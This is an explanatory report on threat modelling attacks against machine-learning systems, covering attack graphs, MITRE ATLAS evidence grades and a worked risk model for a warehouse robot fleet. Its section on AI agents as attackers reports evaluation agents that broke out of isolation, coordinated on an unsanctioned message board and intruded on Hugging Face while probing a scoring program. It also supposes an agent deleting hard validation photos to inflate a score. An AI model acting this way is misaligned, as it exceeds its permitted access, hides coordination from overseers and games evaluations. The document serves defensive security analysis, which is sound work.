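*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, includes questions about how often the team retrains its model and how it checks new training data. The answers help show whether a feedback path exists. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests detecting an attack in progress by watching for sudden changes in feedback, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. The integrator could look for a sudden rise in uncertain photographs from one plant. A patient attacker can keep the rise gradual enough to avoid detection, so the integrator should also limit each plant's share of the training data.

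### Large graphs, guessed preconditions and hidden suppliers

An attack graph can grow very quickly if each node represents everything the attacker holds at one moment. With 30 yes-or-no capabilities, there are 2³⁰ possible nodes, or about a billion. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which extends MulVAL to AI agents, explains that giving each capability or condition its own node avoids this growth. The number of paths can still be enormous. An attack with 20 stages and two options at each stage has only 40 possible steps but more than a million paths. Analysts can search such a graph for a blocking set, but they can't read every path.

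Much of the graph also depends on judgement. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard database of language-model vulnerabilities comparable to the one for ordinary software, so they started building their own from published attacks. Language models can help write the rules, but *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) leaves measuring the accuracy of its generated rules to future work.

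Forgetting a precondition in the rules may produce a path that doesn't exist, which wastes time. Missing a step is more dangerous, because a blocking set that seems complete can leave a real path open. In the five-node example, locking the cabinet and checking signatures wouldn't stop someone who tricked an employee of the integrator into revealing a registry password. Podder and colleagues consider only known vulnerabilities and a fixed configuration, so a newly discovered flaw or a changed firewall setting means running the analysis again.

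Analysts usually can't see inside suppliers' systems, so one option is to draw each supplier as a single node and assume that an attacker controls it. Doing this for the publisher of the recycling model's starting weights adds a path from the publisher, through the integrator's training job, to the arm. That path bypasses both the cabinet and the signature check, though the graph doesn't show how likely an attack along it is.

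## Which entry points real attackers use

An attack graph shows which routes exist, but an operator who can afford to block only two of them this year also needs to know which ones attackers use. Criminals have used some entry points on a large scale, while the evidence for others comes entirely from laboratories.

### Three grades of evidence

In September 2025, MITRE began to give each technique in ATLAS a maturity grade, which states how strong the evidence for its use is:

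- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic or research setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a realistic test, for example when a red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) used it on a realistic AI system.
- Realised: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

A technique's grade depends partly on whether anyone could notice its use. In the July 2026 data, MITRE (2026) grades searching preprints for information about a victim's AI as demonstrated, but searching journals and conference papers as only feasible. Attackers who read preprints probably read the published versions too. Reading a paper leaves no trace on the victim's network, so investigators rarely have anything to record. "Feasible" can therefore mean either that attackers don't use a technique or that nobody could tell if they did.

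The grades also don't measure frequency, since a single incident is enough for "realised". Related techniques can have different grades. Collecting public AI artefacts, such as models, data and software, is graded "realised", but the narrower technique of collecting datasets is only graded "demonstrated".

Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users sort the ATLAS matrix by maturity. The recycling plant could use it to pick the techniques to check first. It should still keep the rest, since some may have low grades only because they are hard to observe.

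### Incidents and exercises in one count

The grades apply to techniques, and the case studies include both crimes and tests. According to MITRE's fact sheet, ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes all the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but its own opening example is a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked one of the company's internal models.

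A red team tested a Microsoft model that automatically allocated cloud resources. The team sent it enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. This is good evidence that query access can be enough to defeat a working system, but it doesn't show that any criminal has done the same.

Members of the public attacked Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 using only the access that Microsoft had given everyone. Tay learned from its conversations, and users fed it coordinated abuse. Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

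### The 89 scenarios of 2022

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) looked for patterns in a larger set of scenarios, with 15 from ATLAS, 14 from research papers and 60 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI. They found that attackers most often targeted the testing, inference, training and data collection phases, and that convolutional neural networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, were among the most targeted models.

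They call all 89 scenarios "real-world", but the collection is weaker than that suggests. The 14 papers include laboratory studies such as the one that introduced FGSM. The 60 incidents came from a search for the word "attack", and only 13 of them involved any technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK. After merging similar records, Tidjon and Khomh had eight:

- An app that spread political propaganda in India
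- A pro-Russian disinformation network on Facebook
- A military drone that attacked fighters in Libya
- Fraudsters who cloned a company director's voice in a $35 million bank theft
- Poachers who got past a South African park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos
- Research by the Chinese company Tencent on Tesla's Autopilot
- A report that three stickers on a road could make Autopilot change lanes, which appears to describe the same Tencent research
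- The theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by software on a blockchain.

In several of these eight scenarios, the attackers used AI as a tool, and the DAO theft didn't involve machine learning. The poachers are the only clear case of criminals defeating a security system that the study treats as AI. Adding the eight to the 15 ATLAS scenarios and the 14 papers gives 37 scenarios with techniques to analyse, more than a third of which are papers.

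The study set out to identify common entry points, but the 14 papers are of little use for that. In eight, the attack ends in evasion, and in four it ends in extracting a model or information about its training data through queries. Tidjon and Khomh's breakdown has no initial access step for any of the 14, because the researchers started with the access they needed. The phase attacked can also differ from the entry point. In an exercise on Microsoft's Azure service, the red team ended by feeding altered inputs to a deployed model, but it had first used valid accounts to enter the internal network, where it found the training data and the model file.

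Tidjon and Khomh also counted reported vulnerabilities in machine-learning software and found that TensorFlow, OpenCV and Notebook were the most prominent. The list is useful for patching, but it doesn't show what attackers exploit. Attackers later hijacked clusters running Ray, another project in the sample, through a design choice its developer doesn't consider a flaw.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* is the closest to a later replication. It starts its literature search from 14 papers and maps 26 ATLAS attacks, which is more ATLAS material than in 2022, but both studies still depend on which cases the catalogue includes. It was also out of date when it appeared, because ATLAS had already grown well beyond 26 cases.

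### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that attackers mostly defeat AI systems by simple means. A gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase a model's error, but computing it requires the model's weights or a good substitute. Attackers who cropped or blurred the images on phishing pages, an example Vassilev and colleagues also cite, needed neither. An attacker who wants to get a fake bank page past a detector can edit the bank's logo in a few minutes and see whether the page stays online.

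This works because the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. If a crude edit fools the detector 1% of the time and the attacker puts up 10,000 pages, about 100 get through. A fraudster can make a living from a success rate that a researcher would consider a failure.

The argument is convincing for phishing, spam and other attacks that people can repeat easily. It applies less well to attacks on robots. Someone who has to walk into a factory and lay a pattern on the belt may get only one attempt, so they would have reason to prepare carefully, perhaps with gradients computed on a stolen copy of the model. Records of fraud are therefore a poor guide to how a patient saboteur would work, even though they show clearly how fraudsters do.

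### The access that researchers assume

For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with what the six most studied attacks require. Every attack was possible for at least some of the systems practitioners described. But research often assumed attackers had access to information that outsiders frequently can't get.

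This is a reason to distrust a threat model copied from a paper, though it is weaker evidence that the attacks won't happen. Practitioners can report who is supposed to have access to their training data, but an attacker can gain that access with a stolen password. The survey also measured opportunities for attack, not actual attacks, so it can't rank entry points by how often attackers use them.

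Both studies predate the wide use of AI agents. An attacker who plants text for an agent to read needs no gradients or inside information, so this newer entry point fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument well.

### AI as target and AI as tool

Reports of "AI attacks" in 2025 and 2026 often describe attackers who used AI, and many of those attacks could have worked against a victim with no AI systems. In a threat model, an attacker's use of AI is evidence about their resources. Evidence about entry points comes from attacks on AI systems.

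In the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, MITRE added campaigns that cover attacks on US water utilities and what it calls an "AI-assisted" breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The attackers in the Mexican case used AI as a tool, and MITRE's summary doesn't describe any AI system as the target. It also doesn't mention AI on either side of the water attacks.

The water campaigns are still relevant to a utility that wants an AI model to control its pumps, because they show that attackers are already interested in such organisations. The utility should assume that the same attackers could reach its model if they got into the network around it, though the campaigns provide no evidence that they would attack the model. Someone who can already send commands to a pump has little reason to fool the software that normally sends them.

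Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a larger set of cases in which AI was the tool. It mapped the activity of 832 accounts to ATT&CK after banning them for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, roughly how well they coordinate the steps of an operation, rather than in technical skill. If this is right, a threat model that rules out complicated attack paths because few people have the skills will soon be wrong. But the data covers only accounts that Anthropic detected on its own service, and a ban doesn't mean that the account's user succeeded in breaking into a system.

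The evidence about entry points is better for ordinary intrusions. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 industry threat reports from 2022 and 2023. Logging in with a valid account was the most frequently reported technique, both for getting in and for moving around afterwards. For incidents that affected several organisations, the next most important ways in were flaws in public-facing applications and phishing. These findings are not specific to AI, but they apply to the computers that store training data and models, which have user accounts and network services like any others.

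### When the attacker is an AI agent

Earlier threat models mostly left out AI agents as attackers. The model hub Hugging Face suffered an intrusion between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and described the events in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. The task people gave them involved attacking computers, but Hugging Face wasn't supposed to be a target.

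METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked more than to steal the answers.

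Besides asking the usual question of who would want to attack a recycling plant, analysts should consider agents that break into a system because it holds something related to their task. Nobody at OpenAI had a grudge against Hugging Face or stood to make money from the intrusion.

The incident also concerns whether an attacker starts inside or outside the system. Suppose the integrator tells an agent to improve a model's score on the validation photographs and gives it an account that can edit them. The agent could raise the score by deleting the difficult photographs. It would be acting as an insider, so no one would have to break in. Read-only access to the validation data would prevent this.

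A single incident justifies listing unsupervised agents as possible attackers, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they will attack. These agents were in an evaluation that encouraged hacking, which probably made an intrusion much more likely than it would be for an agent that answers the integrator's email. The number of agents is also hard to interpret, because RAND's scale of resources counts people, and 700 copies of one model don't have the varied expertise of 700 specialists, though they can try many things at once.

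### What the record leaves out

The cases in catalogues such as ATLAS depend on who contributes them. Cunningham and Dotter credit 16 organisations with supporting the project that added more than 20 case studies. These organisations include five banks and several technology and security companies, but only one major maker of industrial equipment, Siemens. Trend Micro, a security company, promoted its contribution as the first ATLAS case study of a supply chain compromise involving both cloud and container infrastructure. Companies that sell protection for cloud software have good reasons to look for attacks on it and publish what they find.

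The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, and for gaps in its coverage of multimodal attacks and multi-agent systems. MITRE has since added many techniques for agents, so the gap on agents has probably narrowed. Multimodal attacks, which involve images or sound as well as text, matter more for a robot that reads signs.

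Attacks on machines may also be recorded elsewhere. A break-in at a water utility, for example, goes into ATT&CK's industrial section, which lists only 10 campaigns, compared with 57 in the enterprise section. MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, has complained that operational technology gets too little attention (*Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday*, MITRE, 2026).

Physical attacks are also hard to recognise. When a sticker makes the arm pick up a can, staff see one more sorting error, and the sticker is in the bale before anyone looks. Even the poachers' evasion was discovered through the dead rhinos. A login to the registry with a stolen password, by contrast, leaves a log entry with a time, an account and a network address.

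A ranking of entry points could be badly distorted if some attacks are recognised and reported less often than others. Suppose a catalogue contains 20 attacks with stolen passwords and one with an object placed in front of a camera. If investigators recognise and report half of the password attacks but only one in 40 of the physical ones, there were actually 40 of each. A catalogue with no physical attacks can also mislead. If people recognise one physical attack in ten, there is about a 5% chance that 28 attacks would all go unnoticed (0.9²⁸).

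Counts of incidents also depend on how many systems exist. If 10,000 firms run AI in the cloud and 50 of them are attacked, while 100 firms run AI-controlled robots and one is attacked, the cloud has 50 times as many incidents. But a cloud firm's risk is 0.5% and a robot owner's is 1%. (All the figures in these two examples are invented.)

Research is biased in the other direction, because researchers tend to publish attacks that work and usually choose targets that are vulnerable to them. Most of the published sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect. So counting papers probably makes physical attacks look more reliable than they are, while counting incidents makes attempts look rarer than they are.

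### A ranking of entry points

The table applies MITRE's three definitions to known attacks on each part of the pipeline. The grades are a judgement based on those cases, not MITRE's own.

| Entry point | Strongest evidence | Grade | Confidence that attackers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts and exposed services | Two waves of attacks on Ray clusters, and reports on ordinary intrusions | Realised | High |
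| Malicious packages, model files and agent add-ons | The fake torchtriton package, and malware on Hugging Face and ClawHub | Realised | High |
| Ordinary inputs to a deployed model | Phishing pages and fraud against face checks | Realised | High where attempts are cheap and success pays |
| Feedback that a model learns from | Tay, and mass emails aimed at Gmail's spam filter | Realised | Moderate |
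| Public data for pretraining | Experiments with poisoned documents, and the low price of expired domains | Feasible | Low |
| Objects and signals in front of sensors | Tests on real robots and commercial cars, and perhaps the poachers | Demonstrated | Low, but few people would notice |
| Hostile clients in federated learning | Experiments and simulations | Feasible | Low |
| Side channels and memory faults | Laboratory attacks on commercial chips | Feasible | Low |

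The top of the table is the most reliable part. Valid accounts and exposed services would stay near the top even if their recorded share were several times too high, because attackers can use them against every tier. For example, a stolen maintenance password can open a gateway as well as a cloud store. The order of the first two rows is less certain, and they overlap because malicious packages and models are often designed to steal credentials.

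Fraudsters' use of ordinary inputs is also well established, but whether it applies to a particular system depends on how much someone can gain from a wrong answer. A fraudster gets money each time they fool a face check that releases unemployment benefits. Nobody gains much when a sorting arm mistakes a can for a bottle, so the arm's integrator can reasonably rank this entry point lower than a bank would.

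The order of the lower half is mostly guesswork. Sensors rank above side channels based on the access required, not on any count of attacks: an attack on a camera can need only a printed sheet and a visit, while TPUXtract needed a laboratory. The gap between the upper and lower halves is also less reliable for machines than for cloud services, because physical attacks are easy to miss. A company whose robots work among the public should therefore not treat "low" in the last column as an estimate of its own risk.

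Operators can collect better evidence about their own systems fairly cheaply. The recycling plant could keep the camera images from every unexplained stop and from a random sample of sorting errors, so that its staff can check them for recurring stickers, patterns or lights. Without those images, its staff would have no way to tell a deliberate attack from a dirty lens.

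## A worked threat model of a warehouse robot fleet

Suppose a company runs 40 warehouses, each with 50 robots that carry shelves to the people who pack orders. It can pay for only a few security improvements this year and wants to know which to make first. The company is invented, and all the probabilities, harms and scores in this section are illustrative.

### The diagram in words

The team describes the fleet as four flows:

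1. Movement. A robot's cameras feed a detector on its own computer, which finds people, shelves and the printed floor markers that the robot uses to correct its position. Route software then sends commands to the motor controller. A separate laser scanner, wired to the brakes, stops the robot when something near the floor is too close.
2. Tasks. Order software in the cloud sends work to the gateway at each warehouse, and the gateway gives each robot its tasks and routes.
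3. Training. Once a month, each robot trains the detector on its own images and sends a signed, encrypted update through the gateway to a server in the cloud. The server limits the size of each update and averages them.
4. Release. An engineer uploads the new model to the registry, and another approves it. The gateways download approved models and pass them on, and the robots install whatever they receive.

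*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presented a comparable diagram for one robot that takes its plans from a language model in the cloud. It applied STRIDE to the data flows that cross a trust boundary, grouping them into six crossing points. Ordinary intrusion, manipulated sensor data and planted instructions often occurred at the same crossing point, so the warehouse company's network and machine-learning engineers should study each crossing point together.

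Nagaraja and colleagues left out poisoned training data, tampering with the model's supply chain and groups of robots. That was reasonable for a single robot with a rented model, but the warehouse company trains its own detector and runs a fleet, so it has to include all three. It instead states two assumptions, that the cloud provider isolates its customers from one another and that the cameras arrive with genuine firmware.

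| Asset | Trust boundary | Who can cross it today |
|---|---|---|
| The robots' view of the floor | Warehouse floor to camera | Anyone on the floor |
| Tasks and routes | Gateway to robot | Anyone who controls the gateway |
| Training updates | Robot to cloud server | Any enrolled robot |
| Released models | Staff to registry | Engineers with upload or approval rights |
| Gateway passwords | Gateway supplier to warehouse | The supplier's technicians |
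| Control of the motors | On-board computer to motor controller | Any software on that computer |
| The safety stop | Technician to scanner settings | Anyone with the physical key |

The team then picks four attackers. It has no evidence that any of them exists, so the goals are assumptions.

| Attacker | Position | Capability | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion gang | Outside, with a stolen staff account | Replace a model in the registry | Grey-box: can download the model but not the robots' images | Stop all 40 sites until the company pays |
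| Supplier's former technician | Remote, with a password that still works | Send tasks from one gateway | Knows the gateway well and the detector hardly at all | Disrupt one site |
| Temporary worker | On the warehouse floor | Add or move printed markers | Black-box: sees how the robots react | Cause a stoppage |
| Repair contractor | Has one robot in a workshop | Change that robot's training updates | Grey-box: has the model and one robot's images | Plant a backdoor that makes robots stop |

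### Scoring feasibility with five factors

ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard for road vehicles, but nothing stops a warehouse company from borrowing its methods. One of them, the attack-potential method, rates how much an attack demands of the attacker. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the example values from the standard's annex:

| Factor | Levels and values |
|---|---|
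| Time to find the weakness, then develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

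The analyst adds the five values. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a path with several steps, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) uses the value from the most demanding step for each factor. If one step needs an expert and another only a proficient attacker, the path needs an expert.

The team scores its four paths this way:

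| Path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed marker | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
| Gateway | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Registry | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 17 | Medium |
| Hostile training client | 17 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 30 | Very low |

The last rating depends on an uncertain assumption about training. The team assumed that the repair contractor would have to send poisoned updates in several monthly rounds, which takes more than a month and scores 17 for time. If one round were enough, the time score would fall to 4 and the total to 17, which would change the path's rating by two classes, to medium.

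Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in attacks on vehicle hardware. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check when it starts up or installs an update. The rating depends on who attempts it:

- Someone who has to develop the attack, with unlimited access to the part, scores 27 (very low).
- Someone who repeats a published attack on their own unit scores 11 (high).
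- A workshop that repeats it scores 15 (medium).
- A stranger who has to remove the part from someone else's vehicle and put it back unnoticed scores 21 (low).

They recommend rating the attacker who repeats a known attack, because vehicles stay in service for years after someone publishes an attack. The warehouse company should do the same if outsiders can buy used robots of the same model to practise on.

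The standard's annex also gives two quicker methods, one based on how the attacker reaches the target and one on a common scoring system for software flaws. Breier and Hou show that both rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, however weak the protection. Forcing open a gateway's flimsy cabinet would therefore get the same rating as extracting a key from a tamper-resistant chip. A company with equipment on 40 sites should avoid both methods when rating physical attacks.

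Analysts can also compare paths without adding up scores. Breier and Hou say that one path dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and demands no more on any of the five factors. The registry path dominates the hostile client path because an attacker who can install any model on every robot can install a backdoored one, and needs less time to do it. While the registry path stays open, defending against the hostile client does little to lower the company's risk. The gateway path is no harder than the registry path on any factor, but it doesn't dominate the registry path because it reaches only one warehouse.

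### Ranking the four paths

Feasibility doesn't include harm, so the team also estimates a score for each path:

score = chance of step 1 in a year × chance that step 2 then succeeds × harm

It measures harm in warehouse-days. A warehouse-day is one warehouse closed for one day. The score is the average number of warehouse-days the company would lose each year, assuming at most one such attack a year.

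| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 0.10: steal an account that can upload models | 0.30: get a harmful model approved and installed | 100: 40 sites closed for 2.5 days | 3.0 |
| Gateway | 0.15: take over a gateway | 0.50: send tasks that wreck shelves and robots | 20: one site closed for 20 days | 1.5 |
| Printed marker | 0.40: place a false marker | 0.50: make a robot's load hit a rack | 5: one site closed for 5 days | 1.0 |
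| Hostile training client | 0.20: control a robot's updates | 0.05: get a backdoor into the shared model | 40: 40 sites closed for a day | 0.4 |

Attacking the registry ranks first, although its feasibility is only medium, because one success would close every site. Attacking the marker is easiest but ranks third.

The gateway's 0.15 yearly probability covers all 40 gateways. If they are equally exposed and independent, each has a chance of about 0.4% a year. A real flaw makes the path plausible but can't confirm the number. In November 2025, the US National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2025-64307*, which describes a control interface for Brightpick's warehouse robots that people could open without logging in and use to manipulate robot control functions. According to CISA's *ICSA-25-317-04*, nobody had reported an attack using the Brightpick flaws.

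The scores leave out injuries. The team could convert a broken leg into warehouse-days, but the conversion rate would then determine the ranking. ISO/SAE 21434 rates safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately, and the company should at least rate safety separately. The company can require a working laser scanner on every robot regardless of the ranking.

### What a signature check changes

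The company could make each robot check a signature before it installs a model. The team estimates that this would cut the second registry step from 0.30 to 0.03, since the gang would also need a way to sign its model. The registry's score becomes

0.10 × 0.03 × 100 = 0.3

The registry path falls from first place to last, and the gateway path moves to the top with 1.5 warehouse-days a year. The total for all four paths falls from 5.9 to 3.2. The check doesn't help with the gateway path as the team defined it, because the former technician sends harmful tasks without changing the model.

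It also ends the registry's dominance over the hostile client. If getting a signature raises the registry's window-of-opportunity rating from moderate to difficult, the registry path becomes harder than the hostile client on that factor, though it still takes less time. The team now has to consider the hostile client separately.

### One credential for both steps

The figure of 0.03 assumes that an attacker who has stolen an upload account still has nearly all the work of getting a signature ahead of them. Suppose instead that the company uses one administrator account to upload models, approve them and request signatures. A thief with that account needs nothing else, so the chance of the second step is 1:

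0.10 × 1 × 100 = 10

That score is more than three times the score from before the company added signatures, and 33 times the score the company thought it had achieved. Every robot would check the harmful model, find a valid signature and install it.

The team may not know which accounts a thief could get. If *q* is the chance that a stolen account opens both steps, the registry's score is

0.10 × (*q* + 0.03(1 − *q*)) × 100

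This reaches the gateway's 1.5 when *q* is about 0.12. The gateway should therefore rank first only if the team is fairly sure that upload and signing rights are separate. Checking the account settings might take an afternoon and would be much more useful than further debate about whether 0.03 should be 0.02.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) handles such cases by adding the shared cause to the model as a separate event. Here the event would be "the attacker holds an administrator account", with an arrow to each step that the account makes easier. The paper also advises calculating a step only once when several paths share it, because treating those paths as independent gives the wrong total.

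The gateways may have a similar problem if the supplier uses the same maintenance password at every site, because the former technician could then attack all 40. At 20 days each, the harm would rise from 20 to 800 warehouse-days and the score from 1.5 to 60. That score is rough, since dealing with 40 damaged sites at once would probably take longer, and the technician might be caught before reaching most of them, but it is high enough to make separate passwords urgent.

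### Whether the numbers mislead

Numbers of this kind can mislead in several ways. One mistake is to do arithmetic on numbers that are only labels. Many companies rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings, but a 4 on such a scale isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) illustrates the problem with the question of what B times C would mean if the classes were labelled with letters.

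*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example in which a military risk matrix ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the ten-pound spill as the higher risk, but the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

The warehouse scores avoid this error because probabilities and days are real quantities. The attack-potential totals are still partly subject to it. The registry scores 17 and the marker 5, but that doesn't mean the registry is more than three times as hard to attack.

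The larger problem is that the inputs to the warehouse scores are guesses. Suppose the team is 90% sure that each input is within a factor of two of the truth, and that the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. The registry's original score of 3.0 has a 90% range of roughly 0.9 to 10, and the gateway's 1.5 has a range of about 0.5 to 5. The registry is a larger risk than the gateway about three times in four. After the signature check, the gateway is a larger risk than the marker only about two times in three, which is weak support for spending the whole budget on gateways.

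Murray, Barrett and colleagues make such ranges part of the method. They ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between those two. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws many random values from these estimates and calculates the risk each time. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates the total risk when rare outcomes are extreme, and they would model those outcomes separately.

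The same group applied the method to hackers who use AI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. For the warehouse company, this suggests that the harm column deserves at least as much scrutiny as the two probability columns.

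A team can instead use ordered classes such as high, medium and low, which are quicker and don't suggest a precision that nobody has. Zhang and colleagues used letters for likelihood and colours for impact in their pedestrian-detector table, so a reader can see both without multiplying them. But classes hide the size of a difference. A team might rate the registry's second step "low" both before and after the signature check, and so see no improvement. It might also miss how much a shared account matters.

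Ranges are worth the extra work for this company. The team should ignore differences well within the ranges, such as 0.3 versus 0.4, and pay attention to changes that exceed them. Moving from separate accounts to a shared one raises the score from 0.3 to 10, far more than the assumed errors could explain. The company should therefore separate the accounts, even if it doesn't trust any of the exact scores.

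### Controls and tests

The team chooses a control and a test for each path. The last column is its estimate if the controls pass.

| Path | Control | Test | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Robots check signatures, and a second person signs from a separate account | Offer a robot an unsigned model, a wrongly signed one and an outdated one, then let a red team try to get a signature with an upload account | 0.3 |
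| Gateway | Every gateway has its own password, and robots refuse routes and speeds outside their own limits | Send forbidden tasks from a test gateway | 0.3 |
| Printed marker | A robot stops using a marker that disagrees by more than a metre with the position calculated from its wheels | Put copied markers at various distances from where they belong | 0.4 |
| Hostile training client | The server keeps limiting the size of updates | Send backdoored updates to a copy of the training system for several rounds | 0.4 |

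The second step is assumed to fall from 0.50 to 0.10 for the gateway figure and to 0.20 for the marker figure. The estimate for the hostile client stays the same because the server already limits updates.

Breier and Hou give a hardware protection no credit in the rating until the team has the required evidence that it works, and a description of the design doesn't count as evidence. If the company applies this rule to its signature check, the registry stays at 3.0 and in first place until the test is complete. This gives the engineers who built the check a reason to test it soon.

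Repeating the marker test gives a rough estimate of how often the attack succeeds. If a robot ignores the false marker in all of 30 trials, the attack's true success rate could still be almost 10%. Repeating the signature test adds much less, because a robot that rejects an unsigned model once will normally do so every time. The red team should instead spend its time looking for a way around the signature check.

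Service ports are a good place to look for weaknesses, because an attacker who can load software through a robot's service port doesn't need to forge a signature. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation.

### The risk that remains

With all the controls in place, the four scores add up to 1.4 warehouse-days a year, compared with 5.9 at the start. A single year could be much worse than that average. By the team's numbers, the registry attack succeeds in 0.3% of years, and the company loses 100 warehouse-days when it does. The company should therefore also ask whether it could survive such a year. Keeping the previous model on each robot, where a new model can't overwrite it, might shorten the closure from 2.5 days to a few hours.

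Some attacks remain possible despite the controls:

- Two dishonest employees could upload and sign a harmful model together.
- An intruder at a gateway could send tasks that are within every robot's limits but bring a warehouse to a halt, for example by sending all 50 robots down the same aisle.
- A marker half a metre from its proper place would pass the position check.
- A backdoor could fit within the limit on updates, and the test would miss it if the attacker used a method the team hadn't tried.
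- Someone with enough time alone with a robot could insert a device between its camera and its computer. Nagaraja and colleagues include this attacker, who can change the images without any software privileges.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that accepts a risk based on an assumption records the reason so that someone can later check whether the assumption still holds. The warehouse company might accept the risk to the camera device because it affects one robot at a time and the laser scanner still works. The threat model should include that reason and the name of the manager who accepted the risk.

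### When to reopen the model

Breier and Hou list three kinds of event that should reopen a decision: a change in the system's design or in the attackers it has to consider, a new key or a new security decision such as an approval step, and a newly published attack on a type of component that the system uses. For the fleet, that means reopening the affected parts of the model in cases like these:

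- A new supplier. MIT (2025) warns that warehouses are taking on more technology suppliers and connecting more systems, which gives attackers more to aim at. Each supplier may bring its own remote access, so the team should redo the gateway path and check for shared passwords.
- A new sensor. If the company adds a depth camera, it gains an entry point and possibly a useful check on the markers. The old marker tests no longer describe the robot, so the team should repeat them.
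- A new floor plan. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) notes that moving machinery or storage areas may require changes to sensors and networks. A marker that was safe in a wide aisle may matter more in a narrow one.
- A new account, key or approval step. The team should check again whether one stolen credential opens two steps.
- A published attack on a component. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree robots that could spread from one robot to others within range, as IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported. If the warehouse robots had such a flaw, the repair contractor's one robot could infect the other 49 at its site. The attacker would then control 2.5% of the training clients instead of 0.05%.
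- An incident or a failed test. If a gateway is compromised in the first month, the team should look again at its estimate of 0.15 a year.

Most of these events call for a few hours' work on one or two paths. It is harder for the team to hear about them, because the people who buy sensors and move shelves rarely read threat models. The company could ask on its purchase and building-work forms whether the change affects a robot, a gateway or an account, and send every form marked "yes" to the team. It should also review the whole model once a year, because attackers' tools improve even when nothing in the warehouses has changed.
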